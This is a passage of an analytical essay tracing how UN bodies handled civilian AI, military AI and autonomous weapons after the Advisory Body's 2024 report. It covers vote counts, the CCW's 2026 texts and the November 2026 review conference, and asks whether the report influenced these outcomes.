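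The explanation is less convincing, because well-represented countries took up military AI in separate texts. The United States launched the Political Declaration, and the Netherlands, South Korea and Spain hosted the REAIM summits. A civilian initiative may leave weapons out because its members prefer to discuss them elsewhere, rather than because African or Latin American governments are missing.

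The report does not name the First Committee or the Group of Governmental Experts. The Advisory Body urges states to agree on a treaty but does not say where they should negotiate it.

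## What states did after the report

On 22 September 2024, three days after the Advisory Body published its report, world leaders in New York adopted the Pact for the Future, with the Global Digital Compact as an annex. In the Compact, governments promised to create a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on AI governance, the first two of the Advisory Body's seven recommendations. In the Pact itself, they decided only to "continue to assess" the risks and possible opportunities of military AI. The UN has handled civilian AI, military AI and autonomous weapons separately ever since.

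### The civilian panel and dialogue

In August 2025, General Assembly resolution 79/325 set up the panel and the dialogue and limited both to the non-military domain. The Advisory Body had suggested a civilian focus only for its proposed AI office. The limit probably came from the Assembly's own practice, since it had already confined resolution 78/265, on AI and sustainable development, to non-military systems in March 2024, six months before the report.

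In December 2024, the UN General Assembly also separated military from civilian AI. Its resolution *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (2024) "does not cover artificial intelligence in the civilian domain". General-purpose systems fit this division badly, as the Advisory Body had warned. If a company trained a language model and an army later adapted it to propose targets, the civilian panel could study how often the model makes mistakes but, strictly speaking, not the effects of those mistakes when the army uses it.

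UN member states are now divided even over civilian AI. On 24 November 2026 the Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic and development questions, approved a Russian draft on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. Under the draft, states would affirm the UN's role in convening talks on non-military uses of AI in development. It also covers support for the panel and the dialogue. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) gives the date of the UN press release, 25 November, but Aleshin (2026), in *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН принял предложенную Россией резолюцию по ИИ*, a report for the Russian state outlet Vesti, announced the result while it was still the evening of the 24th in New York.

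None of the objections EconoTimes reports was about weapons. The United States said the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches. Ireland, speaking for the European Union, accused the sponsors of trying to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before its substantive discussions had begun. Canada, also speaking for Australia and New Zealand, said its objections were mainly procedural. Zambia abstained because poorer countries had no secured resources to take part in the second global dialogue. The Advisory Body had described this kind of gap in representation.

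Russia replied that its draft did not duplicate any existing process. In 2023 it had objected that the resolution on autonomous weapons, which other states sponsored and which made New York a new forum, did duplicate one. A Russian diplomat quoted by Aleshin presented the 2026 draft as a way to protect developing countries from an AI monopoly of a few states and companies. Russia therefore wants a larger UN role in civilian AI but resists one in weapons.

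### The First Committee's yearly votes

The First Committee has voted on autonomous weapons every autumn since 2023. In the first vote after the report, on 5 November 2024, 161 states voted in favour and 3 against, with 13 abstentions, according to Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024). The plenary adopted the text on 2 December as resolution 79/62, by 166 votes to 3 (Belarus, North Korea and Russia), with 15 abstentions. Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots UN vote should spur treaty negotiations* (2024) stresses that the resolution created a new forum under UN auspices. This forum, a round of informal consultations in New York in May 2025, was open to every state, including the third of UN members outside the CCW, but states did not negotiate a text there.

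After the consultations, Stop Killer Robots urged states to meet again in New York and to write a more ambitious resolution, with the goal of negotiating a treaty in 2026. The UN General Assembly's resolution 80/57, of 1 December 2025, met neither request. It called on the CCW's parties to work towards completing their elements for an instrument "with a view to future negotiations", but set no date, did not say whether the instrument should be legally binding, and scheduled no further consultations. This was still a small advance on 2023, when the Assembly asked only for a report and an agenda item.

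This small advance lost the resolution some support. Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) reports a committee vote of 156 to 5, with 8 abstentions, and the UN General Assembly recorded a plenary vote of 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions. The United States, which had voted yes in 2023, voted against, as did Russia. The draft's 21 original sponsors included Austria, Brazil, Mexico and the Philippines, but none of the seven states that Stop Killer Robots had listed in 2024 as opposed to a treaty or undecided.

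In October 2026, 163 states voted yes, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. The number of yes votes in the committee has stayed between 156 and 164 for four years. That number is impressive, but it is little evidence about the prospects for a treaty, because a state can vote for these resolutions without accepting any limit on its weapons.

Russia and the United States resist new rules for somewhat different reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a second-hand summary of reporting by The Guardian. Russia has argued that existing humanitarian law is enough, while the United States largely prefers to let each state impose its own controls in line with that law.

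The UN General Assembly addressed military AI other than lethal autonomous weapons in resolution 79/239, which it adopted on 24 December 2024. The Netherlands and South Korea, hosts of the first two REAIM summits, introduced the draft, and only Russia and North Korea voted against it. The Assembly affirmed that international law applies throughout a military AI system's life, and encouraged states to exchange views and help one another voluntarily. It also asked the Secretary-General to collect views on military AI, "with specific focus on areas other than lethal autonomous weapons systems", and to list existing and emerging proposals for norms.

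The Assembly asked for less than Box 3 did. It mentioned "human judgment and control over the use of force" among the safeguards states need, but it set no red lines and did not ask for weapons reviews, advisory boards or duties for manufacturers. Its main contribution was to put military software, including tools for targeting advice and intelligence analysis, on the UN's agenda, where it had no regular place before.

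In 2025 the First Committee approved a successor to this resolution and a separate text on AI in the systems that command nuclear weapons. Arms Control Today's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that the United States and Russia opposed both texts.

| First Committee draft | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons, 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 |
| Autonomous weapons, 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 |
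| AI in the military domain, 2025 | 166 | 5 | 5 |
| AI in nuclear command, 2025 | 115 | 8 | 44 |

The nuclear text was by far the most divisive, presumably because it concerns the arsenals of the nuclear powers and the alliances that depend on them. Recorded votes were common that year, however. According to the United Nations, the committee adopted 63 drafts and decisions in the 2025 session, only 14 of them without a vote.

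### The experts' last session

In Geneva, more and more states said they were ready to negotiate. In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 countries that considered the Group's rolling text a sufficient basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). A year later Human Rights Watch put the number at 76. Seventy of these were parties to the CCW, or 55 per cent of all parties, but a single objection could still block negotiations.

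The Group finished its work early on 5 September 2026. AFP reported that 128 countries agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons (*UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*, Citizen Digital, 2026). According to Human Rights Watch, the text also affirms that compliance with international law requires human control and judgment, and it restricts systems that cannot comply. But Russia, the United States and some others insisted on changes. The final version no longer refers to design and development, which, according to Box 3, states should control. It also drops references to reliability, traceability, ethics, predictability and explainability; the ICRC's two proposed bans are based on the last three. It covers only humanitarian law, so it leaves out, for example, the human rights law that governs the use of force by police and border guards outside armed conflict.

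Human Rights Watch, which wants a treaty, still considers the text a sufficient foundation for negotiations. The text does seem sufficient to start them, since the parties now share a description of the weapons and a principle of human control. But supporters of strict rules would first have to regain what they lost in September.

### The Seventh Review Conference

On 22 October 2026, a group of 50 states led by Ireland, including Brazil, France, Germany, Italy and Mexico, proposed a strict timetable. According to Bot Mutiny, an expert group would negotiate for 25 days over three sessions in 2027 and deliver a draft protocol to that year's annual meeting of the CCW. The United Kingdom was not one of the 50 states.

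The conference opened in Geneva on 16 November, and Russia immediately blocked the adoption of the agenda. Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) describes a dispute over the rights of observers. Tariq Rauf, a former official of the International Atomic Energy Agency, gave his personal account to Deen (2026) in *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*. He said that the dispute was about the European Union's right to speak, and that the parties never formally adopted an agenda or rules of procedure and met informally all week. Russia had used a similar tactic against the Group in March 2022.

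Halfway through the week, 98 states supported a legally binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The September figure of 76 counted states ready to start negotiations, so the difference does not mean that 22 more states had come to support a treaty. A government can want a treaty eventually without wanting talks now. The Advisory Body's figure of 120 covered all UN members, not only the CCW's parties, so the count of 98 does not refute it.

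The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding rules, according to *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026), a Reuters report in The Express Tribune. Delegates argued over a few words through the last night and finished after four in the morning on Saturday 21 November. Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate", Løvold writes in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). Rauf told Deen that Russia also had the words "prohibitions and restrictions" removed. Guterres had asked the conference for both in a video message.

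| | Task | Due | Legally binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group's mandate of 2023 | Formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" | November 2026 | Left open |
| Ireland-led proposal | Negotiate a draft protocol | Annual meeting in 2027 | Yes, for states that accept it |
| Decision of November 2026 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" | 2028 | Left open |

The parties moved forward a little, from the elements of an instrument to the instrument itself. The loss of "negotiate" may matter less than the argument over it suggests. In 2019 the General Assembly adopted a Russian-sponsored resolution that set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the committee negotiated a binding treaty. But the CCW's parties asked only for "an instrument", not a convention, so Russia or the United States can spend the next two years arguing for a political declaration.

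The conference's Swiss chair, Julian Thöni, presented the result as proof that multilateral diplomacy still works. One diplomat from a country that wants new law told Reuters the result was "disappointing" but "could have been much worse". The campaign group Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate", according to *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News.

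### The missed date

ABC News describes 2026 as Guterres's deadline for launching negotiations. The Advisory Body endorsed a more demanding call, quoted by Stop Killer Robots, for states "to conclude by 2026 a legally binding instrument". States missed both deadlines. Even the keenest supporters of a treaty had given up on the 2026 date before the conference began, since the Ireland-led plan would have produced a draft protocol only in late 2027.

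Guterres leaves office at the end of 2026, so the next two years of talks will go on without the person who set the date. If they end in 2028 without a binding text, supporters could negotiate a treaty outside the CCW. Rauf mentions the "Oslo Process" as a model, in which states that had failed to agree on cluster munitions within the CCW negotiated a separate treaty in 2007 and 2008. No state could veto that treaty, but the United States, Russia and China never joined it. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could contain the strict prohibitions that the CCW's parties dropped, but it would leave out the states whose weapons cause the most concern.

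The General Assembly could also vote to open treaty talks. It is uncertain whether enough of the 163 states that supported the 2026 resolution would vote for this, because the Assembly has so far asked them for much less.

### Signs of the report's influence

States did not cite *Governing AI for Humanity* in resolution 79/239 or resolution 80/57, although it would have fit naturally in both. In the first, the UN General Assembly took note of the Pact for the Future, a Security Council meeting on AI and two reports by the Secretary-General. In the second, it noted the Secretary-General's calls for a binding instrument with prohibitions and regulations. This shows that his campaign reached the negotiators, but not that the Advisory Body helped, since he made those calls before it reported.

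In both resolutions, states warn of three of the five dangers in Box 3, in similar wording: an arms race, a lower threshold for conflict and the spread of the technology to non-state actors. The Assembly had already named these three in resolution 78/241 in December 2023, so if either body borrowed from the other, it was more likely the Advisory Body.

The timing also has simpler explanations. The CCW's parties had set the Group's mandate and its 2026 deadline ten months before the report appeared, and the First Committee's series of resolutions on autonomous weapons was already a year old. Resolution 79/239 came soon after the report, but its sponsors had been running summits on military AI since 2023. Two resolutions are a small sample, though, and diplomats may have used the report in speeches or working papers without citing it in the final texts.

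The scientific panel and the global dialogue are better evidence of influence, because they closely match two of the Advisory Body's recommendations. But governments adopted the Compact only three days after the final report came out, after months of negotiation. They could have taken the ideas from the Advisory Body's interim report or from its members' consultations.
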